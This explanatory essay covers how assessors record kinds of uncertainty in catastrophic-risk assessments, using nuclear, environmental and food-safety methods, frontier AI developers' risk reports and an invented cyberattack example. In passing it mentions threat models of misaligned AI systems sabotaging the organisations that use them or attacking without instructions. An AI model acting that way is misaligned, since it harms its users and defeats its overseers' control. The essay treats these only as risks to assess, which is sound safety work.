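# Distinguishing kinds of uncertainty when documenting catastrophic-risk assessments

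## What a catastrophic-risk assessment claims and why its uncertainty needs sorting

A catastrophic-risk assessment is a written argument about how a very large harm could come about, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. Engineers developed the methods for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. The companies that make the most capable AI models now publish assessments of dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage the organisations using them. Assessors usually admit to being unsure, but they can be unsure for quite different reasons, and the reasons matter to whoever has to act on the result. Specialists in engineering, environmental policy and food safety have developed ways of recording these reasons separately.

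### Risk as a set of scenarios

A widely used definition of risk comes from two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer consists of a scenario *s*, a likelihood *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the full list of answers:

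*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, as many people do. The certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives both equal one expected death, but people would plan for them differently. Kaplan and Garrick instead ordered the scenarios by damage and added up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage.

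When people see such a curve, someone will ask how confident the analysts are in it. Kaplan and Garrick make sense of that question by distinguishing frequency from probability. A scenario's frequency is how often it would occur if the same course of action were taken many times. It is a fact about the world even if nobody ever runs the experiment. Probability, in their usage, measures a state of knowledge. An analyst who does not know the frequency can spread probability over its possible values, which turns the single curve into a family of curves.

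The list of scenarios can also be incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, worried about accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability from the years of operation in which no unlisted accident had happened. This works better for reactors with a long record than for a technology that changes every few months. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allowed for unlisted routes to harm in its August 2026 assessment and rated the risk from them low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, summarises the argument for that rating as, in essence, that Anthropic had tried hard to think of every route.

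The same paper's distinction between hazard and risk also applies directly to AI. A hazard is a source of danger, and a risk is the chance that the danger causes damage. Safeguards reduce the risk without changing the hazard. The ocean is a hazard, for example, but the risk of crossing it is much smaller in the *Queen Elizabeth* than in a rowboat.

### Threat models and uplift

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it supplies the scenario, and the likelihood and damage still have to be estimated. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for cases with an adversary who intends harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, applies it to any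 specific way a model might pose a threat, including harm that a model causes on its own. The wider sense is more useful here because some of the most serious AI scenarios have no human attacker.

Companies can also use a threat model to decide which capabilities to track. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a plausible causal pathway from a capability to severe harm before the company will track that capability as a danger.

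Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using an AI model. Measuring it requires a baseline, which is what the same person could have done without the model. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a set of cyberattack models used to assess uplift in four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often an attack succeeds, and how much harm a successful attack does. They also warn that baseline data are becoming harder to find as attackers make AI a routine part of their work.

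### From test results to "the risk is low"

Under its policy, Anthropic chooses and specifies its threat models, gathers evidence about what its AI models can do and how they behave, and describes the safeguards in place. It then judges how much risk remains under each threat model and overall, and decides whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It publishes the outcome as a risk report, a document in which an AI developer argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is.

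Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) illustrates this route. In one of its threat models, a moderately resourced team, perhaps with expert backing, develops and uses a novel chemical or biological weapon that does far more damage than COVID-19 did. Someone must attempt this, the attempt must succeed, and the weapon must then be released, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic judged each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

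Tests of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, gave mixed results. The model scored 0.603 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, against 0.14 for people with PhDs. It passed the lower threshold on all six multi-step computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three. But in an uplift trial, where PhD-level experts drew up protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, the protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the concern. Experts who probed the model over two days found that it really helped with the speed and breadth of research but was a poor source of new ideas. Anthropic's strongest filters did not yet cover every use in this threat model, so the case for safety relied on the model's limited abilities. The verdict was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

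No one calculates a likelihood at any step in this process. A person reads a mixed set of scores, recalls the threat model, and makes a judgment. That may be the best anyone can do, but it means that the word "low" is a different kind of thing from the test scores. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be a likelihood and an amount of harm. Jackson and colleagues add that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists. They are a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use it or what would happen if they did.

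Other developers use other methods but face the same gap. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, builds scenarios from a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability, and sorts AI models into green, yellow and red zones. All the models it covers were placed in green or yellow. According to the paper, any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

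### An invented example

A simpler case, with invented figures, helps show what "low, but uncertain" might mean. Criminals attempt 20 serious cyberattacks a year with the help of an AI model. The chance that an attempt succeeds is either 1% or 10%, and the assessors find the two figures equally credible.

If the probability is 1%, the attackers succeed on average 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. If it is 10%, they succeed on average twice a year. Averaging the two possibilities gives 1.1 successes a year, which the assessors know is wrong because it matches neither rate they consider possible. Kaplan and Garrick recommended expressing this kind of uncertainty as a probability distribution over the unknown frequency. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, called this format the most general and most useful of the three ways to express a likelihood, ahead of a frequency alone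 and a probability alone.

The example does not measure uplift, because it counts attacks made with AI help, including some that would have succeeded without it.

### Four things "uncertain" can mean

Suppose the assessors summarize all this as "the risk is low, but uncertain". "Low" understates the risk if the true figure is 10%. "Uncertain" is the bigger problem, because a decision-maker could read it in at least four ways, and each calls for a different response.

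It could refer to chance. Say the assessors have established that the success probability is 1%. They still cannot say what next year will bring. Most years will pass without a successful attack, some will see one, and now and then there will be two. Analysts call this aleatory uncertainty: variation that the assessor puts down to chance and does not expect to reduce by further study. More research into the attackers' success rate would be a waste of money here. The sensible response is to buy protection, whether as insurance, backups or stronger defences. A traveller cannot order a calmer ocean but can book a bigger ship. (Insurance does have a limit that matters for catastrophes. It spreads losses over many years and many customers, so it is little use against a loss that would ruin the insurer too.)

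The word could also refer to missing knowledge. Whether the figure is 1% or 10% has an answer, but the assessors don't know it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or better models could reduce, so the natural response is to commission a study.

The study's value can be estimated for a safeguard that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and costs as much each year as the damage from 0.4 of a successful attack (again, invented figures). The safeguard prevents 0.1 attacks a year if the success probability is 1%, which does not justify its cost, and one a year if the probability is 10%, which does. A decision-maker who has to choose now should buy it, because on average it prevents 0.55 attacks, a net gain of 0.15. One who could learn the true probability first would buy only in the 10% case, for a gain of 0.6 half of the time, or 0.3 on average. For a one-year decision,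 a study that settles the matter is therefore worth up to 0.15 of an attack's damage. If the safeguard cost only 0.05, the study would be worth nothing to this decision, because the safeguard would be worth buying either way.

A study can also be too small to measure a low risk. Kaplan gives the example of testing a chemical at low doses. If a hundred mice take it and none falls ill, the experimenter learns that the illness rate is not high, but finding out how low it is would take thousands of mice.

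A harder possibility is that no probability is defensible. The attackers might be using a kind of AI tool that nobody has seen in action, and the assessors might have written down 1%, 10% and "equally credible" because the form had boxes for them. Whether this situation ever arises is disputed. Kaplan and Garrick would deny it, because they see probability as the tool for handling a lack of data, so having too little data can never be a reason to do without it. By contrast, Aven (2010) reports in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* that the policy scholar Andy Stirling considers risk assessment irrational and unscientific where strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes does not exist.

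Kaplan and Garrick are surely right that an assessor can always produce a number, but their case for trusting it assumes that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. That assumption gives a decision-maker little help when well-informed experts disagree widely about the same evidence. In that case, the calculation about the safeguard cannot be done, because it needs the two success rates and the weights on them. The decision-maker can still choose a robust option, one with tolerable results across the whole range of possibilities. For example, offline backups limit the damage from a successful attack whether attackers succeed 1% of the time or 40%, and releasing an AI model to a small group of users first lets the developer change plans later.

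Finally, a definite number may have little evidence behind it. The 1% and the 10% could come from ten years of incident records or from a casual conversation, and they would look the same on the page. The response is to discount the number by allowing that the true value may be well outside the stated range, giving other evidence more weight, and not basing an irreversible decision on it. Discounting does not mean assuming a smaller risk, because if the evidence for a low figure is weak, the real figure may well be higher. Assessors can record the quality of the evidence next to the number, as the NUSAP notation requires.

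METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's February 2026 assessment, on the risk from AI systems automating research. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. Its recommendations included a larger sample for Anthropic's internal surveys of how staff use the models.

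Real assessments often mix several of these meanings. Anthropic gave more than one reason for its "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons. Nobody can know much about weapons that do not exist yet, which is close to having no defensible probability. The evidence is also weak because the tests are hard to connect to the threat. And the company had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most, though it could do that work and said it planned to. Extending the filters would add protection, but Anthropic worried that it would hinder legitimate research in the life sciences. The summary rating alone does not include these reasons or the concern about research.

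Uncertainty can change a risk rating. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, however, the company's arguments supported "very low", and it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Readers couldn't tell from the rating alone whether the models had become more dangerous or the assessors had become less sure.

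## Defining the question and listing what is uncertain

Some uncertainty comes from the wording of a question. Two assessors who disagree about whether an AI model "gives meaningful uplift" may agree on every fact but mean different things by "meaningful". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, has a test for this problem. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson et al., 2018) calls a question well defined if someone could, at least in principle, determine the answer in a way that assessors would be sure to agree on. Assessors can check this by describing an experiment, study or procedure that would settle the question, even if it would be too expensive to carry out.

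They also advise assessors to check the draft question word by word. Ambiguous words, such as "high", need a definition or a number. So do words such as "negligible" and "safe", because they imply a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which at EFSA is for decision-makers to make, not assessors.

### Rewriting "the model gives meaningful uplift"

The phrase "the model" is already ambiguous, because a developer may offer one model with and without safeguards and may update it several times a year. A first revision would be "Version 1 of the model, with its safeguards on, gives meaningful uplift."

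The word "gives" leaves open who receives the uplift and for what task. A model might help a beginner a great deal without helping an experienced criminal at all. If the assessors decide to ask about beginners, the claim could become "Version 1 of the model, with its safeguards on, gives computer science graduates with no hacking experience meaningful uplift in breaking into a specified test network within five working days."

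"Uplift" needs a measure and a baseline. The measure can be the share of people who succeed. The baseline is harder to choose, because a model that greatly improves on a search engine may barely improve on last year's models. With both filled in, the sentence reads: "A meaningfully larger share of computer science graduates with no hacking experience break into a specified test network within five working days with version 1 of the model, safeguards on, than with a search engine and the AI models that were public before version 1 was released."

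The remaining term, "meaningfully", is the policy judgement. The assessors could ask the decision-makers for a threshold, say ten percentage points. Or they could drop the threshold and change the question to "By how many percentage points is the share higher?", leaving the decision-makers to decide how many points would worry them.

The question now passes, because someone could recruit a very large number of such graduates, assign them at random to work with or without the model, and count the successes. It is also narrower, because it covers computer science graduates rather than criminals, and a test network rather than a real one with people defending it. To conclude anything about crime, the assessors must extrapolate from the trial, and they should list that extrapolation as a separate uncertainty. The new question is still an improvement, because they can investigate how a test network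 differs from a real one, while the word "meaningful" gave them nothing to investigate.

In Anthropic's assessment of novel weapons, the cut-off for critical failures is close to well defined, while the verdict of "low risk" is not.

The invented example of 20 serious cyberattacks a year also needs definitions of an attempt and a success. If every fraudulent email counts as an attempt, there will be many thousands of attempts and the success probability will be tiny. So an attempt here means everything one criminal group does against one organisation in a calendar year, provided the group uses the AI model in at least one step. The attempt succeeds if it costs the organisation more than $1 million.

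### Where to look for uncertainty

Once the question is fixed, assessors can search for what they do not know about it. Benford and colleagues tell them to examine every input, such as data and estimates, and every method, including their own reasoning, and to report the uncertainties in a list or table. Assessors can easily overlook something, and several groups have designed aids for the search.

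One of the best known comes from Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, who wrote for analysts using models to advise policymakers. A model in their sense can be as simple as a diagram of boxes and lines. They describe each uncertainty by its location, its level and its nature. The possible locations are:

- **Context:** what the analysts have put inside and outside the boundary of the problem.
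- **Model:** the relationships it assumes (its structure) and its technical implementation, which a software bug can spoil.
- **Inputs:** data on the current system, and the outside forces that change it.
- **Parameters:** the constants in the model.
- **Outcome:** the accumulated effect of everything above on the result.

The level of uncertainty ranges from complete knowledge to total ignorance, with three useful categories in between. With statistical uncertainty, analysts can use probabilities to describe what they do not know. With scenario uncertainty, they can give a range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. With recognised ignorance, they know they do not understand the mechanism and have little basis even for scenarios. The nature of an uncertainty is either epistemic or what Walker and colleagues call variability, which corresponds to aleatory uncertainty.

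Walker and colleagues' matrix has a row for each location and columns for the levels and natures. One uncertainty can belong in several cells. For example, uncertainty about an input may be partly statistical and partly recognised ignorance. They therefore suggest numbering the uncertainties so that a reader can follow each one across the matrix.

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency adopted a modified version. In the *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (2003), van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues added rows for data and expert judgement, and two sets of columns. Analysts use one set to rate the backing for a piece of information as weak, fair or strong, and the other to rate how far their choices depended on values, from small to large. They mark important items A, B or C and leave unimportant ones blank. In a companion table, they can describe each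 source of uncertainty and justify its classification. That table may be the most useful part, because readers need to see the reasons for a classification before they can dispute it.

Nuclear engineers use a shorter list, tied more closely to action. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause a reactor accident, and how often. The model itself represents the aleatory uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides the epistemic uncertainty by what analysts should do about it.

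*Parameter uncertainty* concerns the value of a number in the model, such as the failure rate of a pump. Analysts give the number a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. *Model uncertainty* arises when experts have no agreed way to represent something, such as how the seals on a coolant pump behave after they lose cooling. Analysts typically make an assumption, then repeat the calculation with other assumptions to see how much the result changes.

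*Completeness uncertainty* is the possibility that the assessment has left out a pathway to harm. When analysts know about an omission, such as a plant's missing earthquake analysis, they can add the missing part or make a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that it matters little. Neither remedy works for a pathway nobody has thought of, so the regulator relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

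### The cyberattack example, link by link

The **number of attempts** is uncertain, although the example treats 20 as a known count. Some victims do not report attempts, and many cannot tell whether the attackers used AI. Better records would reduce this parameter uncertainty. They would help less with predicting next year's number, which depends on how many criminals adopt the model. A price cut or a new tool could change that abruptly.

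**Success probability.** Whether the probability is 1% or 10% is also parameter uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues emphasise that when analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of several events, an error in the data affects all the estimates together. Here all 20 attempts share one unknown probability. An analyst who gives each attempt an independent 5.5% chance gets the right average of 1.1 successes a year, but badly underestimates the risk of very bad years. The chance of four or more successes comes out at about 2%, when it should be about 7%. Nearly all of that 7% comes from the possibility that the probability is 10%.

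**Effect of the AI model.** The example does not measure uplift, and adding it requires choosing how to represent the AI model's effect on attacks. Suppose the true success probability is 10%, so that two of the 20 attempts each year succeed. If the AI model has doubled the number of attempts without improving them, it accounts for one success a year. If the same 20 attempts would have happened without it, each with an 8% chance of success, it accounts for 0.4. Uncertainty about which representation is right is model uncertainty. More precise data on today's attacks would not resolve it, because they do not show what would have happened without the AI model.

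**Defenders' response.** The example assumes that the success probability stays the same all year. Reactor analysts often make a similar assumption about the failure rate of standby equipment, but Drouin and colleagues caution that the standard probability models do not suit every situation. These models suit crime less well than equipment such as pumps, because victims learn from attacks. If a new method works 10% of the time for the first five attempts and 1% of the time for the other 15, once defenders have adapted, the attackers succeed 0.65 times a year on average. Neither of the example's two success rates, held constant, gives that result. Attackers can also adapt to the new defenses, so assessors should try several patterns of change in the success rate.

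**Loss.** The example includes a count of successes but no figure for damage beyond the $1 million minimum. Insurance claims could provide one for ordinary incidents. The largest losses are harder to estimate, because several curves may fit the ordinary claims equally well but give very different estimates for an attack that closes a country's hospitals. The assessors also have to decide whether to measure deaths and lost revenue on one scale, which is a value choice they can record in the Dutch matrix.

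**Missing pathways.** The example covers only criminal groups and leaves out spies, disgruntled employees and AI systems that attack without instructions, each of which could add to the total. The assessors can list these known omissions, but for pathways they have not thought of, they can only add the "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick proposed.

The following table sorts the six links by Walker and colleagues' categories. The last column gives the type that Drouin and colleagues would assign to the epistemic part.

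| Link | Location | Level | Nature | Epistemic type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Input | Statistical; scenario if use of the model shifts | Both | Parameter |
| Success probability | Parameter | Statistical | Epistemic | Parameter |
| Effect of the AI model | Model structure | Scenario | Epistemic | Model |
| Defenders' response | Model structure | Scenario | Both | Model |
| Loss | Input | Statistical; scenario for the largest losses | Both | Parameter and model |
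| Missing pathways | Context | Recognised ignorance | Epistemic | Completeness |

### Criticisms of the categories

Another assessor could fill in several of these cells differently. Someone who takes "equally credible" at face value would call the uncertainty about the success probability statistical, while someone who does not would call it scenario uncertainty. If the model included a number for how fast defenders learn, their response could be classed as parameter uncertainty instead of structural uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can argue there is no precise line between parameter and model uncertainty. Van der Sluijs and colleagues make a similar point about the line between epistemic uncertainty and variability, which in practice often depends on the researcher's choice.

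Complaints of this kind are common in environmental science, which has many typologies of uncertainty. Skinner, Rocks and Pollard (2014) reviewed 30 of them in *A review of uncertainty in environmental risk*. In a separate paper, *Identifying uncertainty in environmental risk assessments* (2014), Skinner, Rocks and colleagues judged the categories in existing typologies to be largely overlapping, contradictory and subjective.

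Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, criticised the Walker matrix for having imprecise levels and for covering the uncertainties of modellers but not those of decision-makers. They also objected that classifying an uncertainty does not help an analyst choose a method to apply to it. Their most damaging objection is that a list with one row per uncertainty can lead readers to assume that the effects simply add up, when uncertainties often interact.

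The cyberattack example shows how much this can matter. If the number of attempts is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and is independent of the success probability, the average is still 1.1 successes a year. But a more capable AI model might attract more criminals and make each of them more effective. If 30 attempts always go with the 10% success rate and 10 attempts with the 1% rate, the average rises to 1.55. The two rows of the table would look the same in both cases, but assessors can show the difference by giving the connection its own row. The checklist in Benford and colleagues includes dependency between sources of uncertainty.

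Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues, including most of the matrix's original authors, replied in *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"* (2006). They agreed that interactions need analysis, but described the matrix as an aid to identifying and communicating uncertainties before analysing them. Its main purpose was to reduce the chance of overlooking something important. They conceded that their broad definitions make it hard to apply consistently. When researchers used it to question experts about the risks of genetically modified crops, the experts' opinions on the uncertainty varied widely, and the researchers had difficulty telling real disagreement from different readings of the terms. Asking the experts to justify their answers helps somewhat.

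This is a good defence of the matrix as a checklist, because an assessor who puts the defenders' response in the wrong row has still noticed it. Benford and colleagues likewise advise assessors not to spend too much time matching uncertainties to the types in their own list. It is probably better to organise the search for uncertainties around the steps of the threat model, as in the six links above, and to use the categories as prompts at each step.

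The defence is weaker when the category determines what the assessors do next. Suppose they realise they left out attacks by foreign governments, and respond by widening the range for the success probability. They have treated a completeness problem as a parameter problem. The wider range still describes 20 attempts by criminals, and the count leaves out the governments' attacks.

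## Separating chance variation from lack of knowledge

The distinction between aleatory uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) affects the arithmetic more than the other distinctions above. An assessor who confuses the two can miscalculate the probability of an attack even when every input figure is right.

### Where the line falls

Many engineers describe the difference between chance variation and lack of knowledge as a fact about the world. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito et al., 2026) defines aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the person analysing it. Wind loads on a building involve both, because the wind itself varies and engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records. Longer records improve those estimates but don't reduce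 the variation in the wind.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Two competent modellers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently. For example, an insurer with ten thousand clients treats whether an employee opens a criminal's email as aleatory. The employer's security team may call it epistemic, because the team could send staff fake emails and find out who opens them.

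This is probably the better view for risk assessment, because it doesn't require settling whether the world contains any true randomness. It also explains an oddity in the National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard. Before someone flips a coin, the uncertainty about the result is all aleatory. Once the coin has landed but nobody has looked, the uncertainty is all epistemic, yet a rational person would accept the same bets as before.

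Even if it makes no difference to a bet, the label separating chance variation from lack of knowledge is worth keeping because most risks resemble many flips of a coin, and the assessors may not know whether the coin is fair.

### Shared ignorance makes outcomes dependent

In the invented example, criminals make 20 attempts a year, and each succeeds with a probability *p* of either 1% or 10%. If the assessors knew *p*, and one attempt's result did not affect another's, the chance of at least one success in a year would be

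1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

This comes to 18% if *p* is 1% and 88% if *p* is 10%. The assessors find the two values equally credible, so their overall probability is the average of the two results, 53%.

Averaging *p* before applying the formula overstates the chance of at least one success, because all 20 attempts share one unknown rate. The average is 5.5%, which gives 68%. But if the rate is 10%, a year is likely to have more than one success, and successes after the first add nothing to the chance of "at least one".

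Over two years and 40 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 33% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one, for an average of 66%. An analyst who started from the one-year figure of 53% and treated the two years as independent would get 1 − 0.47², or 78%.

The years are not independent for these assessors. They don't know the rate, which is the same in both years, so the first year's outcome is evidence about the second's. After a year with no successful attack, they should assign 87% probability to the lower rate, and their probability of a success in the following year falls from 53% to 27%. After a year with at least one success, it rises to 76% instead. Neither update requires any change in the criminals' behavior.

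Assuming independence can also understate the danger. It puts the chance of a success in *both* years at 28%, when it is actually 40%. An organisation that could survive one bad year but not two would be badly misled. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that analysts may miss this kind of dependence if they model the character of the uncertainties incorrectly. Engineers can also calculate the probability without assuming anything about dependence, but the range gets much wider. In the tank pressure system that *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) analyses, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 4 in 100,000 if independence is assumed and about 19 in 100,000 if the dependence is unknown.

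It therefore helps to ask how often *p* takes a new value. Throughout the table, *p* is assumed to be equally likely to be 1% or 10%, so the average is always 1.1 successes a year.

| How *p* takes its value | At least one success in a year | At least one in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Once, and it then stays the same | 53% | 66% |
| Afresh each year | 53% | 78% |
| Afresh for each attempt | 68% | 90% |

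In the top row, *p* might reflect how good the AI model is at hacking, which is a lasting fact that the assessors do not know. In the middle row, it might depend on whether criminals find a serious flaw in some popular program that year. In the bottom row, half of all organisations might have weak defences, and criminals might pick targets without knowing which ones these are. "Either 1% or 10%, equally credible" describes all three rows, so an assessment that records only that phrase omits which one applies, and the reader needs to know that.

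### Nested simulation

With one unknown number, anyone can do the calculation by hand. Real models have dozens of uncertain inputs, and analysts who want to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart often use two-stage, or nested, Monte Carlo simulation. (Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs.) It works like this:

1. Label every uncertain input as aleatory or epistemic.
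2. In the outer loop, draw one value for each epistemic input. Say the draw for *p* is 10%.
3. In the inner loop, hold that value fixed and simulate many years, drawing the chance events afresh each time. With *p* at 10%, each simulated year has 20 attempts, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success.
4. Record a summary of the inner loop, such as the share of simulated years with at least one success. Here it will be close to 88%.
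5. Go back to step 2, draw again, and repeat until the results settle down.

The output is a collection of probabilities. In the example, about half are near 18% and half near 88%. An analyst can report them as the "epistemic probability of an aleatory probability", as *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes for the wind-induced movement of tall buildings. For the cyberattacks, the report would read: "There is a 50% probability that the yearly chance of a successful attack is 88%, and a 50% probability that it is 18%." Pooling all the simulated years gives a single figure, 53%.

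The inner loop has to simulate enough years per draw. With only 100, sampling error alone would shift the 18% by about four percentage points in either direction, and a reader could mistake that variation for lack of knowledge about the criminals.

### Logic trees in earthquake studies

Earthquake hazard specialists have had to account for both chance and open disagreement between experts. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their average estimates differed significantly at most sites, and nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation. This led to the formation of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993.

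The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), told analysts to represent the range of interpretations that informed specialists could support, and how credible each one is, rather than expect a consensus. The current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018), keeps that aim and calls for models that address both aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty.

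Analysts typically use probability distributions for chance variation, such as when the next earthquake comes and how much the shaking varies between similar earthquakes. They represent lack of knowledge with a logic tree, which branches wherever experts can defend different answers, for example about whether a fault is active or which equation best predicts the shaking. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at any branching point add up to 1. A path from trunk to tip is one complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. Analysts calculate a hazard curve for each path, which produces a weighted family of curves like the one Kaplan and Garrick described.

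A small tree for the cyberattacks could begin with the defenders' response. Suppose the assessors put a weight of 0.7 on a success rate that stays constant all year, and 0.3 on one that starts at 10% and drops to 1% after five attempts, as defenders adapt. The constant branch then divides equally between 1% and 10%. The tree has three paths:

- Constant at 1%: weight 0.35, with an 18% chance of at least one success in a year.
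- Constant at 10%: weight 0.35, with an 88% chance.
- Falling from 10% to 1%: weight 0.3, with a 49% chance.

The weighted average is 52%, almost the same as before. Nearly all the spread comes from the choice between 1% and 10%, so with these weights, research on that choice would narrow the estimate much more than research on how defenders adapt. Earthquake analysts make the same kind of comparison when they calculate each part of a tree's contribution to the total variance. All of this assumes the assessors can defend the weights.

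### When the bands mislead

Nested simulations and logic trees both produce a band of probabilities, such as 18% to 88%. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that the width of a nested simulation's band may not measure how unsure the assessors are. Readers will naturally interpret the width that way for both methods.

Suppose the assessors know that *p* is 10%, and that the number of attempts varies by chance from year to year, with 10 and 30 equally likely. The chance of at least one success is 65% in a year with 10 attempts and 96% in a year with 30. The overall chance is 80%, and the assessors have no uncertainty about that figure. But an analyst who puts the number of attempts in the outer loop will report a band from 65% to 96%. The band is useful for showing how sensitive the result is to the number of attempts, but readers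 can't distinguish it from a band that reflects ignorance about the probability.

A page from the University of Waterloo illustrates the point with a pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through the wall. The times taken by these two stages vary randomly. Nested simulation gives very different bounds on the probability of a leak depending on whether the starting time or the growth rate is in the outer loop, although the average stays the same. The page calls this a first-order problem because the analyst knows the distributions of the inputs, so the probability of a leak is a fixed number. Nested simulation suits second-order problems, in which the parameters of those distributions are also uncertain. The original cyberattack example is second-order because *p* is an unknown parameter, so its band does describe ignorance.

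In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2012), Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, working at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested how much the labels can matter in a realistic model. They modelled a weld in a reactor pipe that may crack over 60 years of use, and calculated the pressure at which it would fail. They compared eight cases. In the first seven, only the labels changed and the input distributions stayed the same. In the eighth, the parameters of two distributions were also uncertain. Each case used 3,000 outer draws with 3,000 inner draws for each, giving nine million failure pressures.

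When the analysts pooled the nine million results, the cases were virtually identical, because pooling discards the labels. The cases differed in the outputs that kept the labels. For example, a cautious decision-maker might ask for the average failure pressure that the weld exceeds with 95% epistemic probability. That figure varied between cases by more than 30 megapascals, about twice the pipe's normal operating pressure. The results fell into two clusters, depending mainly on how the analysts had labelled the stress that welding leaves in the metal.

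Unwin and colleagues concluded that findings which separate chance variation from lack of knowledge are unlikely, in general, to hold if the uncertainties are relabelled, and that analysts who believe in the distinction need more consistent grounds for assigning labels. They used one simplified model and compared figures that a decision-maker might use, without testing any actual decisions. Still, the result suggests that the choice of label can affect an assessment's findings. Assessors could at least record, next to each label, what study would reduce the uncertainty and how often the uncertain quantity takes a new value.

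### When a decision-maker needs the split

The National Research Council panel that reviewed SSHAC's work raised a more general objection, that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on how detailed the model is. There is little of it if analysts treat earthquakes as striking at random across a region, but much more if they model individual faults, because nobody knows how many faults there are or where they lie. Both models give about the same average hazard, but the detailed one puts a much wider uncertainty band around it. A decision based on the edge of the band therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

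The panel agreed that the distinction helps analysts question experts and choose research, but was less sure how much it helps the people who use the final result, some of whom may need only the average. Drawing on work by the engineer Daniele Veneziano, the panel argued that the average is enough if it will not change during the life of a project. If new knowledge might change it, the decision should account for that. For example, the owner of a nuclear plant faces a large bill for rebuilding if the estimated hazard rises past a legal limit, but gains only modestly if the estimate falls.

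This seems to be the best reason for giving decision-makers the two parts separately. In the invented example, the assessors' probability for the coming year is 53%, and after one year of data it will move to either 27% or 76%. If *p* instead took a new value by chance each year, the probability would stay at 53%. A company deciding whether to release an AI model it could not later withdraw should care which case applies, even though the first-year probability is the same in both.

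Li and colleagues go further than the panel and want engineers to keep the two parts separate in the results. In one of their examples, a structure fails if the load exceeds its resistance. When they treat the averages and spreads of both as known, the probability of failure is 0.27%. When they allow modest ranges for those four numbers, the probability ranges from 0.005% to 2.8%. They advise engineers to try such simple bounds first. If the bounds are too wide to support a decision, and more data could help, engineers can give the unknown numbers probability distributions and update them as measurements arrive.

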